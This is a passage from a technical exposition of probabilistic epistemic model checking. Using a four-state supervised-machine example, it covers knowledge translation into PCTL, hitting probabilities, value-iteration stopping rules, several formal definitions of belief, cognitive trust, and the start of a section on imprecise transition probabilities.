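When the fault first appears, the technician knows that the machine is still running, since a healthy machine cannot break down in a single step. One tick later, the technician no longer knows this. An agent with perfect recall remembers everything it has observed, but it can still lose knowledge of the present because the machine's state can change. Checking what the technician knows about the supervisor's knowledge requires storing the supervisor's own set of candidate states with each of the technician's candidates. The number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of states.

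More memory splits classes and never merges them, so an agent that knows a fact about the machine from its current observation would also know it with a clock or with perfect recall. If a designer is unsure how much an operator remembers, the observational semantics is therefore the cautious choice for showing that the operator knows about a danger. For secrecy, perfect recall is the safer assumption, because a protocol may hide a secret from an eavesdropper who sees only the latest message but reveal it to one who has kept them all. Huang, Luo and van der Meyden assume perfect recall in *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge*. They implemented their algorithm in MCK and used it to verify what agents know, and with what probability, in the dining cryptographers protocol and in a protocol for oblivious transfer, where a receiver obtains information without the sender learning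 which part.

### Translating knowledge into PCTL

PRISM has no operator K, but translating PCTLK into PCTL would make this established tool usable with little extra work. According to Termine and colleagues, Wan and colleagues proved in 2013 that PCTLK checking reduces to procedures that PRISM can run. In the thesis *Probabilistic and Epistemic Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wan (2015) transforms the interpreted system into a Markov chain and the formula into PCTL, then compares the method with MCK and MCMAS on running time and how well it scales to larger models. This comparison measures efficiency but does not test whether the translation preserves the meaning of K.

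Indistinguishable states are alternatives to the present, while next states are possible futures. PCTL's temporal operators only look forward in time, so a careless translation could wrongly replace "in all indistinguishable states" with "in all next states". Suppose a machine must warm up for one tick before it runs. During the warm-up, "running" is false now but true in every next state, so with this replacement an agent would know that the machine was already running. The definition of knowledge rules this out, because an agent can only know what is true.

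In the four-state example the mistake is harder to notice. The machine has some chance of staying in each state, so each state is one of its own next states, and the rule never counts a false statement as known. But it still gives wrong answers. In s4 the technician cannot tell whether the machine has finished or is healthy and still running, yet under the next-state rule the technician knows that it has finished, because the only next state is s4 itself. In s2 the supervisor sees a green panel and knows that the machine is running, but under the rule the supervisor does not know this, because the machine may break down or finish at the next tick. If the next states are those of the machine's own transition matrix, the rule also gives every agent the same knowledge, since the matrix does not depend on the agent.

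Two tests can expose a faulty rule. Kφ must never be true where φ is false, and it must have the same value in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. The next-state rule fails the second test in the four-state example, where the technician would know "finished" in s4 but not in s1. If a translation passes both tests on a model, the states where it makes Kφ true form whole classes inside Sat(φ), so it never makes Kφ true there when the agent does not know φ. It might still make Kφ false in states where the agent does know φ.

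A correct translation is possible with *local propositions*, which are statements whose truth depends only on one agent's local state. Lomuscio and Penczek mention earlier work that used them to turn questions about time and knowledge into questions about time alone. In a Markov chain, PRISM could check each of the agent's local states to see whether, from the start of the system and with probability one, φ is true whenever the agent is in that state. For the supervisor and "not faulty", the answer is yes for blue and no for green and red. "The panel is blue" can then replace "the supervisor knows that there is no fault" throughout the formula.

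This gives the same result as the partition algorithm because a finite chain has a positive probability of visiting every reachable state. One counterexample anywhere in a class therefore brings the probability below one. The method needs a separate check for each local state, and the replacement is valid only for the model that produced it. If an engineer redesigned the machine so that a healthy machine could no longer develop a fault, s2 would become unreachable, and the supervisor would also know from a green panel that there was no fault.

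## Computing hitting probabilities and what agents know about them

To check what an agent knows about the probability of a future event, the partition algorithm needs the event's probability from every state. The basic quantity is the *hitting probability*, the probability of ever reaching a set of target states from a given start state. Much of the literature calls it the reachability probability.

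### One equation for each state

Let h(s) be the hitting probability from state s. If s is in the target, h(s) = 1. Otherwise the system has to take at least one step, and its chances after that depend only on the state it lands in. The hitting probability is therefore the average of the successors' hitting probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities:

h(s) = the sum of T(s, s′) × h(s′) over all states s′

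In the four-state example, s1 is the healthy machine, s2 the machine with a hidden fault, s3 the broken-down machine and s4 the finished one. With "finished" as the target, the equations are:

- h(s1) = 0.4 h(s1) + 0.1 h(s2) + 0.5 h(s4)
- h(s2) = 0.2 h(s2) + 0.6 h(s3) + 0.2 h(s4)
- h(s3) = h(s3)
- h(s4) = 1

A broken-down machine stays in s3 forever, so any number c satisfies the third equation, the one for h(s3). The other two equations then give h(s2) = 0.25 + 0.75c and h(s1) = 0.875 + 0.125c. With c = 1, every state has the value 1, as if a broken-down machine were certain to finish. The right value is c = 0, which gives 0.875 from s1 and 0.25 from s2, the smallest solution without negative numbers.

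In every finite Markov chain, the hitting probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution. To see why, let hₖ(s) be the probability of reaching the target from s within k steps. At k = 0 this is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere, so no non-negative solution lies below it. Averaging larger numbers gives a larger result, so a solution that is at least hₖ in every state is also at least hₖ₊₁ in every state. Every non-negative solution is therefore at least as large as every hₖ and their limit, which is the hitting probability. Larger solutions also count paths that never reach the target. In the formula for h(s1), for example, c has the coefficient 0.125, the probability that a healthy machine eventually breaks down.

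A checker can search backwards from the target along the possible transitions and set h to 0 in every state the search does not find. Quatmann and Katoen (2018) note in *Sound Value Iteration* that the solution is then unique, so the checker can use any standard method for linear equations. The equation that Termine and colleagues print omits the weights T(s, s′) and adds up the values of all states, which in this example would require h(s2) + h(s3) = −1, but their algorithm does include the weights.

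### Iteration, time bounds and "until"

The checker can also use the numbers hₖ to compute the answer. It gives each target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then repeatedly replaces the value of each non-target state with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. For example, after two updates the value at s1 is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.72.

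| Steps | Finished, from s1 | Finished, from s2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.812 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.8496 | 0.2496 |
| no limit | 0.875 | 0.25 |

This procedure is called *value iteration*. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes it as the most common method in probabilistic model checkers, because it is fast and handles large models. Each row of the table also gives the exact answer to a time-bounded question. For example, a healthy machine finishes within three ticks with probability 0.812, which the checker computes in only three rounds.

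For "φ until ψ", the value is 1 where ψ is true and 0 where neither φ nor ψ is true. The checker takes averages only in the remaining states, where φ is true and ψ is not. For "not faulty until finished", a hidden fault now counts as failure, so s2 and s3 both have the value 0, and the equation for s1 becomes h(s1) = 0.4 h(s1) + 0.5, which gives 0.833. The difference from 0.875 is the probability that the machine develops a fault and finishes anyway. A time bound again limits the number of rounds, and within three ticks the probability is 0.78.

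Reaching a state *within* two steps is different from being there *after* two steps. From s1, the machine develops a fault within two steps with probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14. But the probability that "faulty" is true at the second step is only 0.12, because with probability 0.02 the machine develops a fault at the first step and finishes at the second. Bounded "eventually" refers to the 0.14. "Next" refers to the state after exactly one step, so the checker averages once and doesn't hold the target's value at 1.

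### What an agent knows about the odds

The formula P≥0.8(eventually finished) is true in s1 and s4, where the hitting probabilities are 0.875 and 1. In s1, the supervisor does not know that the formula is true, because s2 is in the same class and has a hitting probability of only 0.25. The strongest lower bound the supervisor knows there is 0.25.

In general, an agent knows that a probability is at least b if and only if the smallest value in its equivalence class is at least b. The strongest lower bound it knows is therefore the minimum over the class, and the strongest upper bound is the maximum. For the probability of finishing, this gives:

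| State | Actual probability | Bounds the supervisor knows | Bounds the technician knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.875 | 0.25 to 0.875 | 0.875 to 1 |
| s2 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.875 | 0 to 0.25 |
| s3 | 0 | exactly 0 | 0 to 0.25 |
| s4 | 1 | exactly 1 | 0.875 to 1 |

When the fault sensor is clear, the technician knows a high lower bound on the hitting probability, because that probability is high in both s1 and s4. A checker that stores the minimum for each class can test every threshold b without repeating the calculation.

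The same rule applies to groups. In s1, the bound that everybody knows is 0.25, the smaller of the two agents' bounds. Their distributed knowledge includes the actual value, 0.875. The only lower bound that is common knowledge is 0, the minimum over all four states.

For a supervisor with a clock, the lower bound is 0.875 at tick 0 and drops to 0.25 at tick 1 if the panel is still green. One way to define belief is as an average over the class, which would fall only to 0.75. A designer who wants the supervisor to know that success is likely could let it read the fault sensor, which would raise its bound in s1 to 0.875 without changing the machine.

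### Knowing the odds and coming to know

PCTLK allows the knowledge operator outside or inside the probability operator, and the order changes the meaning. K(P≥b(eventually φ)) means the agent knows now that φ will come true with probability at least b. To check this, the checker computes the hitting probabilities of φ and then examines the classes. P≥b(eventually Kφ) means that, with probability at least b, the agent will at some point know φ. Here the checker first finds the states where the agent knows φ and then computes the probability of reaching them.

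If φ is "faulty", it is true in s2 and s3, but the supervisor knows it only in s3, where the panel is red. The probability that the supervisor will come to know of a fault therefore equals the probability of a breakdown.

| Event | Probability from s1 | Probability from s2 |
|---|---|---|
| the machine is faulty at some point | 0.167 | 1 |
| the supervisor knows of a fault at some point | 0.125 | 0.75 |
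| the technician knows of a fault at some point | 0.167 | 1 |

Neither order implies the other. In s1, the supervisor knows that the probability of a fault, now or later, is at least 0.15, since the smallest value in its class is 0.167. But the probability that it will ever know of a fault is only 0.125. For "finished", the supervisor does not know in s1 that the probability of finishing is at least 0.8, but with probability 0.875 it will come to know that the machine has finished, because the panel will turn blue.

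A requirement for an alarm should have K inside "eventually", since an alarm is meant to let somebody know about a fault. It should also specify when they must know. The supervisor learns of a fault only when the machine breaks down, which is too late to prevent the breakdown. A better formula is "eventually, the machine is running and the agent knows that it is faulty". From s1, this has probability 0 for the supervisor and 0.167 for the technician.

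### When to stop iterating

Without a time bound, value iteration approaches the answer but may never reach it, so the checker needs a rule for stopping. The traditional rule is to stop when no value has changed by more than a small amount, such as 10⁻⁶, since the previous step. But the error can still be large when this happens. Suppose a machine finishes at each tick with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷, fails with probability 10⁻⁷ and otherwise keeps running. It eventually finishes with probability 0.9. The first step raises the value from 0 to 9 × 10⁻⁷, a change of less than 10⁻⁶, so the checker stops and reports that the machine will almost certainly never finish.

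Quatmann and Katoen demonstrated this failure in PRISM and Storm, two widely used probabilistic model checkers. They ran standard value iteration on a five-state *Markov decision process*, a model in which some transition probabilities depend on a choice of action. The correct answer was 0.75. With the precision set to 10⁻⁶, both tools returned 0.7248. Setting it to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, an error of about 0.0003, still far larger than 10⁻⁸.

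A similar Markov chain in the same paper shows how such an error arises. After three steps, the chain has reached the target with probability 0.00003 and a dead end with probability 0.00001, and is otherwise undecided. If later steps settle the undecided part at about the same rate, then once the undecided probability has fallen to about 0.033, the value changes by less than 10⁻⁶ per step. Three quarters of that remaining probability, or 0.025, would eventually reach the target, which is almost exactly the error in the tools' answer.

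*Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that no stopping rule with a guarantee was known until a few years earlier, and that all model checkers relied on a best effort. *Interval iteration* provides such a rule by running the averaging step on two sets of values, one that starts at 0 in the undecided states and one that starts at 1. The true value always lies between them, so the checker can stop when the gap is small enough. The checker must set states that cannot reach the target to 0 in both sets. Otherwise s3 would keep the value 1 in the upper set, and the upper values for s1 and s2 would never fall below 1.

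The guarantee can take many iterations to obtain. On the model with the answer 0.75, interval iteration gave a correct result in both tools but needed roughly 300,000 iterations. Quatmann and Katoen's alternative, *sound value iteration*, gets tighter bounds from the same steps. For each undecided state it tracks x, the probability of having reached the target within k steps, and y, the probability of still being undecided after k steps. The state's hitting probability is x plus y times some average of the hitting probabilities of the undecided states. Those probabilities all lie between the smallest and largest values of x / (1 − y) across the undecided states.

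The upper limit holds because, at the undecided state with the largest hitting probability M, M is at most x + yM and therefore at most x / (1 − y). The same reasoning with the smallest hitting probability gives the lower limit. For example, after two steps from s1, x is 0.72 and y is 0.22. The ratio x / (1 − y) is 0.72 / 0.78 = 0.923 for s1 and 0.24 / 0.96 = 0.25 for s2. The hitting probability from s1 therefore lies between 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.775 and 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.923 = 0.923.

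| Steps | Interval iteration, from s1 | Sound value iteration, from s1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.625 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 0.775 to 0.923 |
| 3 | 0.812 to 0.904 | 0.835 to 0.894 |

On Quatmann and Katoen's slow Markov chain, the ratio was 0.75 in all three undecided states after three steps, so the method found the exact answer immediately. This case is unusually favourable. The average speed-up across their benchmarks was about 20%.

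Another approach is to guess an upper bound and then test it. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a set of values is a valid upper bound if one averaging step raises none of them. Suppose the guesses for the machine are 0.9 for s1, 0.3 for s2, 0 for s3 and 1 for s4. One step lowers the first two to 0.89 and 0.26 and leaves the others unchanged, which proves that a healthy machine finishes with probability at most 0.9.

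For lower bounds, Chatterjee and colleagues require that one step lowers none of the values. They also require evidence that every state with a positive value can reach the target, because the first condition alone would accept the value 1 in every state. They proved the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and generated a certificate checker from the proof. Users can therefore check a result without trusting the model checker that produced it.

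*Optimistic value iteration* uses the same kind of test. It iterates until the traditional stopping rule is met, raises the values slightly and checks whether they are now upper bounds. If they are not, it continues iterating. For the very slow machine, adding 10⁻⁶ to the first result gives 0.0000019. One more step raises this to about 0.0000028, so the test fails and the iteration continues. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes interval, sound and optimistic value iteration as the most important earlier work on the problem.

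A user still has to choose the method and the precision. In the Storm tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) analyse a children's board game with about 22,500 states. The best winning probability is computed as 0.631 at the default precision of 10⁻⁶, but as 0.582 at a precision of 0.1. They report that ordinary value iteration, optimistic value iteration and a third method agree on this game. However, the game lasts only about 22 rounds on average, so this is weak evidence that the methods would agree on models that settle slowly.

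Checking a knowledge formula requires accurate values in more states than an ordinary query does. To report the probability of finishing from s1, a checker can stop when the gap at s1 is small. To determine what the supervisor knows in s1, it also needs a reliable value for s2, because an error there could change the result for the whole class. For threshold formulas, the method in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) continues interval iteration until the gap is small in every state, and accepts a state only if its whole interval meets the threshold. A checker can sometimes stop much earlier. After one step of interval iteration, the upper value for s2 is 0.4, which proves that the supervisor does not know that the probability of finishing is at least 0.8.

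Accepting only whole intervals can cause an error when the true value equals the threshold. From s1 the probability of finishing is exactly 0.875, but in exact arithmetic the lower values never reach it, so the checker would reject "at least 0.875" in s1. If it then treated "less than 0.875" as true there, it would wrongly conclude that the supervisor knows this statement when the panel is green, because the statement is true in s2. To avoid this, the checker can mark s1 as undecided. It should then report that an agent knows a statement only if every state in the class definitely satisfies it, and that the agent does not know it only if some state in the class definitely fails it. In all other cases it needs to solve the equations exactly.

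## What it means for an agent to believe, and how each meaning is checked

Knowledge has one standard definition in these models, but belief has several, which can give very different results for the same supervisor looking at the same green panel. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be wrong. A supervisor with correct probabilities can still be wrong about a particular machine, or the probabilities themselves can be wrong, for example if the supervisor expects half as many faults as there are. Some definitions allow only the first kind of error, so they cannot represent an agent that misunderstands the system.

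### Conditioning on the observations

Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability*, gave each agent a probability distribution at each state, so that formulas could express how probable an agent considers a fact. This distribution is usually a prior over histories, conditioned on what the agent has observed.

The algorithm of Huang and colleagues does this conditioning one tick at a time. It gives each state s a weight w(s), which is the probability that the system has produced the agent's observations so far and is now in s. At the next tick, the weights change as follows:

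new w(s) = the sum of w(t) × T(t, s) over all states t, if s fits the new observation, and 0 otherwise

The agent's probability for a fact is the total weight of the states where the fact is true, divided by the total weight of all states. In the four-state example, one green reading after the start leaves weight 0.4 on the healthy state s1 and 0.1 on s2, which has a hidden fault. The agent's probability that the machine is healthy is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

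The checker computes the supervisor's probability that the machine will finish by averaging the hitting probabilities, 0.875 from s1 and 0.25 from s2, weighted by the supervisor's belief in each state. After one green reading, the average is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75. This method is correct because the future of a Markov chain depends only on its present state, so earlier readings affect the result only through the weights.

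| Green readings after the start | Healthy | Hidden fault | Will finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.705 |
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.304 | 0.685 |
| limit | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The supervisor becomes less confident even though it sees only green, because healthy machines keep developing faults. But faulty machines stop running sooner than healthy ones, and eventually the two effects balance. From probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, one more step gives weights of 0.267 and 0.133, still in the ratio two to one.

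A green panel only rules states out, but conditioning can also use evidence that is more likely in some states than in others. Suppose the supervisor has a vibration sensor that reads "high" in 90% of ticks when there is a fault and in 20% when there isn't. Observations in these models are functions of the state, so the modeller splits each running state into two, one with a high reading and one with a low reading. If the panel is green at the first tick and the vibration is high, the weights are 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for a healthy machine and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a faulty one. The supervisor's probability that the machine is healthy is then 0.47 instead of 0.8, and its probability of finishing is 0.54.

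Huang and colleagues' checker handles formulas about a single agent's knowledge and probabilities after a fixed number of steps. The formulas can compare the agent's current probability for a fact with its prior probability, so they can express the secrecy requirement that an eavesdropper's probability for a secret be the same after all the messages as before them. Van der Meyden and Patra proved that the problem becomes undecidable for agents with perfect recall when there is no fixed limit on how far formulas look ahead.

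Since the supervisor's prior is the machine's own Markov chain, the probabilities the supervisor assigns are correct on average. The machine is healthy in 80% of the runs in which the panel is green at tick 1. A particular machine may be faulty despite a green panel, but the supervisor cannot be misinformed about machines in general. To represent a misinformed agent, the modeller has to give it a different prior.

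### Betting against someone who knows more

Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, showed that the right distribution also depends on whom the agent is betting against. In their example, one agent tosses a fair coin and sees the result, but a second agent does not. Before the toss, the second agent's probability of heads is 1/2. After the toss, there are two reasonable answers. The probability could still be 1/2, because the second agent has learned nothing, or it could be either 0 or 1 without the agent knowing which, because the coin has already landed.

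Which answer is right depends on who offers the bet. An agent whose probability for a fact is at least α should accept a bet on it that returns at least 1/α dollars for each dollar staked. The second agent's probability for heads is 1/2, so it should accept a bet on heads that returns two dollars per dollar staked if a third agent who has not seen the coin offers it. The second agent then breaks even on average. It should refuse the same bet from the agent who tossed the coin, because the tosser could choose to offer it only when the coin shows tails, and the second agent would then lose every time, however high the promised return.

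To find out what agent i can safely bet on φ against opponent j, the checker takes each state that i considers possible and computes the probability of φ given the combined knowledge i and j would have there. Agent i can rely on a probability of α if the result is at least α in all of these states.

Suppose the supervisor sees a green panel at tick 1 and bets that the machine will finish. Against an opponent who also sees only the panel, the probability of winning is 0.75 in both running states. Against the technician, who sees the fault sensor, it is 0.875 in s1 and 0.25 in s2, where the machine has a fault, so the supervisor can rely only on 0.25. A bet that returns $1.40 per dollar is worth $1.05 on average against the first opponent, but $0.35 if the technician offers it only when the machine has a fault.

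The figure of 0.25 is also the strongest lower bound on the probability of finishing that the supervisor knows. K(P≥b(eventually φ)) describes what an agent can rely on against an opponent who sees the whole state, while ordinary conditioning describes what it can rely on against one who sees no more than the agent does. Random wear isn't timed to the moment when the supervisor is most mistaken, so the average of 0.75 is suitable for ordinary faults. An attacker who can read the machine's internal state might wait for that moment, so the bound of 0.25 is safer against attacks.

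Halpern and Tuttle add two other adversaries. One makes every choice that the model doesn't assign probabilities to. The other decides when the bet takes place if the agents have no clock. Against an opponent who sees only the panel but can choose the tick, a supervisor without a clock can rely on only a 2/3 probability of finishing, the limit in the table.

### Counting states

Chen, Primiero and colleagues (2016), in *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic*, define a degree of belief that needs no probabilities at all. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) They call the logic COGWED. An agent's degree of belief in φ is a simple ratio:

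(number of states in the agent's equivalence class where φ is true) / (number of states in the class)

The checker goes through the classes as it does for knowledge, but it calculates what share of each class lies inside Sat(φ) and adds the class to the answer if that share meets the threshold. Belief of degree 1 is the same as knowledge, which requires the whole class to lie inside Sat(φ). For a group, the checker uses the classes for distributed knowledge, as if the members had pooled their information.

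When the panel is green, the supervisor's class is {s1, s2}, so its degree of belief that the machine is healthy is 1/2 at every tick. COGWED's temporal formulas come from CTL and contain no transition probabilities. The supervisor therefore has degree 1 for "on some path, eventually finished" and degree 0 for "on all paths, eventually finished", and neither degree measures how likely the machine is to finish. If we added PCTL's probability operator, the supervisor's degree of belief in "finishing has probability at least 0.8" would be 1/2, because this is true in s1 but not in s2.

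Chen and colleagues justify counting by the principle of indifference, which gives equal weight to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one of them. But the result depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. If an engineer replaced s2 with three states for three causes of the fault, the degree of belief that the machine is healthy would fall from 1/2 to 1/4, although neither the machine nor the evidence had changed. Counting also ignores evidence that does not rule states out. After a high reading from the vibration sensor, one healthy and one faulty running state remain possible, so the degree of belief stays at 1/2.

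In the dining cryptographers protocol, when the announcements reveal that one of the others paid, a cryptographer who did not pay should consider each of them equally likely to be the payer. Chen and colleagues verified this for up to 14 cryptographers with a prototype checker, which took 47 seconds for the largest case. Conditioning would detect a leak caused by biased coins, but counting cannot, because the bias changes the probabilities of the states and not their number.

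Chen and colleagues' main case study concerns Air France flight 447, which crashed after its speed sensors gave wrong readings and the pilots failed to recognise a stall. They modelled the aircraft and what a pilot could see of it, with about 160,000 reachable states. The model contained no failure rates for the sensors, so they measured belief by counting. They found 25 states in which the aircraft was stalling but the pilot's degree of belief in a stall was below 5%. In the five states where it was below 1.5%, ice had made the speed sensor unreliable, the nose was up, and the aircraft was flying so slowly that the stall warning had switched off. If the pilot then lowered the nose, which is the right response, the aircraft sped up and the warning came back on.

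This search is useful because it finds situations where the instruments give a pilot little indication of the danger. The figure of 1.5% is a share of states in a model with only five levels of speed and three attitudes, and a finer division could change it. It is not the probability that a real pilot would assign to a stall. Chen and colleagues say that they did not aim to represent the accident accurately.

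Chen and colleagues define a second version of belief for agents without memory or a clock in a system whose transition probabilities are known. They give tick n the weight (1 − β)βⁿ, where 0 ≤ β < 1. This amounts to a prior over how long the system has been running, with a mean of β / (1 − β) ticks. Using the system's long-run distribution instead can give absurd results. Suppose a new machine breaks with probability 0.1 at each tick and nobody repairs it. In the long run it is certainly broken, so an agent that could not see whether it was broken would be certain that it was, even when the machine was new. With Chen and colleagues' weights, the agent's degree of belief that the machine is broken is 0.1β / (1 − 0.9β), which is 0 for β = 0, 0.47 for β = 0.9 and 0.91 for β = 0.99.

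The checker applies this version by solving a system of linear equations for the weighted probability of each state and then taking ratios within each class. For the supervisor with a green panel, the degree of belief that the machine is healthy is (1 − 0.2β) / (1 − 0.1β). This is 0.90 when β = 0.9 and stays above 0.88 for every value of β. A supervisor with a clock has a lower degree of belief at tick 1, 0.8. The panel is always green at tick 0, but only in half of all runs at tick 1 and in 22% at tick 2. For a supervisor without a clock, a green panel is therefore evidence that the machine has only just started.

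A degree of belief can also measure how much support a belief has. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Graded Belief* (2021) represents an agent by a *belief base*, a stored collection of information, and determines what the agent would still believe after k pieces are removed. If the supervisor has two separate reports that the machine has finished, it would still believe this after losing either one. *Graded Distributed Belief* (Lorini and Rozplokhas, 2025) applies a similar idea to groups and computes the strength of a shared belief from the members' belief bases. These measures help find beliefs that rest on a single source, but they don't indicate how often such beliefs are true, since two unreliable reports may be worse evidence than one reliable report.

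### Predictions from the agent's own matrix

An agent may misunderstand how the system behaves. Termine and colleagues allow for this with a belief operator that uses a separate transition matrix Tⁱ for each agent i. Agent i believes that φ will eventually be true with probability at least b if the hitting probability of φ, computed with Tⁱ, is at least b from every state in i's equivalence class. They define the operator for interval-valued matrices, but it works the same way when the probabilities are exact.

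Suppose the supervisor thinks that a healthy machine develops a fault with probability 0.05 and stays healthy and running with probability 0.45, when the true values are 0.1 and 0.4. Under its own matrix, the probability of finishing from s1 is (0.5 + 0.05 × 0.25) / 0.55 = 0.932, higher than the true value of 0.875. But the supervisor cannot rule out s2, where the probability is still 0.25. The strongest lower bound on finishing that it can believe under this operator is therefore 0.25, the same as with the correct matrix.

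The error would matter if it concerned the worst state in the class. Suppose the supervisor also thought that a faulty machine finishes with probability 0.6 at each tick and breaks down with probability 0.2, when the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The hitting probability from s2 would then be 0.75 under the supervisor's matrix. Whenever the panel was green, the supervisor would believe that the probability of finishing was at least 0.75, although the true probability in s2 is 0.25.

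This operator is closer to knowledge than to an ordinary estimate. If the agent's matrix is correct, "believes that the probability is at least b" means the same as "knows that the probability is at least b". More green readings don't change the result, because the supervisor's class and matrix stay the same. The operator also cannot express beliefs about the present. If φ is "healthy", the operator concerns the probability that the machine is healthy now or at some later time. That probability is 1 from s1 and 0 from s2, so the supervisor has no positive lower bound for it when the panel is green.

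Conditioning can also use the agent's matrix. With the first mistaken matrix, one green reading gives weights of 0.45 to s1 and 0.05 to s2, so the supervisor believes the machine is healthy with probability 0.9. It then estimates the probability of finishing as 0.9 × 0.932 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.864, while the correct value is 0.75. This represents an agent that learns from its observations but interprets them using a faulty model of the machine.

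All this assumes that Tⁱ contains the agent's expectations about the whole system, not its own behaviour. The supervisor only watches, so a matrix of its behaviour would contain nothing about how often machines fail. Termine and colleagues' worked example does not settle which reading they intend, because it checks a knowledge formula with the pooled matrix and never uses the belief operator.

### Beliefs about what others intend

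When people and robots work together, each has to judge what the others want and plan to do, which events so far may not reveal. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) therefore gives each agent a set of goals and an intention in addition to its physical state. A *preference function* gives the probabilities that one agent assigns to another's possible goals or intentions. An agent's beliefs depend on these functions and on what it observes.

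They illustrate the problem with a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests with Bob, he can turn the combined 15 dollars into 40. He then either shares, so that each has 20 dollars, or keeps everything. A purely selfish Bob would keep the money, so Alice would do better not to invest. But if she thinks that Bob intends to share with probability p, investing gives her 20p dollars on average, which is more than her original 10 if p is above one half. Alice can't learn Bob's intention from anything she sees before she invests, so the modeller has to supply p.

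We can add the same idea to the supervised machine. Suppose the technician intends either to repair every fault, so that a faulty machine is healthy again at the next tick, or to leave faults alone. The supervisor believes with probability 0.6 that the technician intends to repair faults. If the technician does repair them, the machine never breaks down and is certain to finish eventually. If the technician leaves them alone, the earlier figures apply. After one green reading, the supervisor's probability that the machine will finish is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9.

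A second green reading is also evidence about the technician. The panel is green at both ticks with probability 0.30 if the technician repairs faults and 0.22 if not. By Bayes' rule, the supervisor's probability that the technician repairs faults rises to (0.6 × 0.30) / (0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.22) = 0.67. Its probability of finishing rises slightly, to 0.903, whereas in the original example the same reading lowered it from 0.75 to 0.705. If the technician never repairs anything, the supervisor is becoming more confident for a bad reason, and a red panel would correct its belief only after the machine had broken down.

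Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik use beliefs of this kind to define trust. Alice has *competence trust* in Bob if she believes he is able to do a task, and *disposition trust* if she believes he is willing to do it. She has *dependence trust* if she believes she needs him for the task or is at least better off relying on him. In the machine example, the 0.6 measures the supervisor's trust in the technician's disposition, while the technician's competence is assumed because repairs always work. Their logic extends PCTL and can express, for example, that Alice will eventually trust Bob with at least a given probability. They were motivated partly by concern about over-reliance on automation, which they illustrate with a fatal crash of a Tesla in autopilot mode.

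Checking beliefs in this framework is undecidable in general because they depend on the whole history, but Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik identify restricted cases that a program can check. The preference functions are a more practical difficulty. An engineer can estimate a machine's fault rate from records, but has much less evidence for how likely a particular colleague is to have a particular intention.

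### Choosing a definition

Suppose a requirement states that after one green reading the supervisor must believe that the machine will finish with probability at least 0.7. The requirement holds under conditioning, which gives a probability of 0.75, but fails under the operator that takes the minimum over the class, which gives 0.25. A specification that uses the word "believes" is therefore incomplete without a definition of the word. The chosen definition also determines what information the modeller has to find.

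| Definition | Can the probabilities themselves be wrong? | How does evidence change the belief? | What must the modeller supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the system's own chain | no | by ruling states out and by changing their weights | starting distribution, transition matrix, observations, memory |
| Counting states | yes | only by ruling states out | states and partition |
| Discounting over time | yes, if β is unsuitable | through the current observation only | starting distribution, transition matrix, partition, β |
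| Minimum under the agent's own matrix | yes | only by ruling states out | partition and a matrix for each agent |
| Goals and intentions | yes | by changing the weights of states and intentions | a game, possible goals and intentions, preference functions |

Conditioning is the best default when good estimates of the transition probabilities exist. It shows what a well-designed monitor should conclude from its readings, so a real monitor's estimates can be judged against it. It is also the right choice for testing whether a protocol leaks a secret to an observer who knows how the protocol works. If the observer has no clock but the modeller can estimate how long such systems usually run, discounting is a reasonable substitute.

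Counting is most useful early in a design, before anyone has measured failure rates. An engineer can use it to find dangerous states that look like many harmless ones, then examine each one. Because the degrees of belief depend on how finely the model divides the possibilities, they are better for deciding where to look first than for setting a safety threshold.

The operator with a separate matrix suits an agent whose program contains an explicit model of the system. The modeller can copy that model and check which guarantees the agent would wrongly accept. A language model contains no such matrix, so the modeller would have to estimate one from its behaviour. Preference functions are worth the extra work when success depends on another agent's willingness to help, though it is still sensible to repeat the check with several values. In the machine example, the supervisor's probability of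 finishing after one green reading is 0.75 + 0.25p, where p is the probability it assigns to the technician repairing faults. This meets the requirement of 0.7 for every p, but would meet a requirement of 0.85 only if p were at least 0.4.

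## Checking when the transition probabilities are not known exactly

The checks so far used an exact probability for every transition, but engineers rarely have exact probabilities. Maintenance records may show only that a healthy machine develops a hidden fault with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 per tick, and that probability may rise as the machine ages. A checker can then calculate lower and upper bounds on each hitting probability and determine what an agent knows about those bounds.

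### Sets of distributions in place of single numbers

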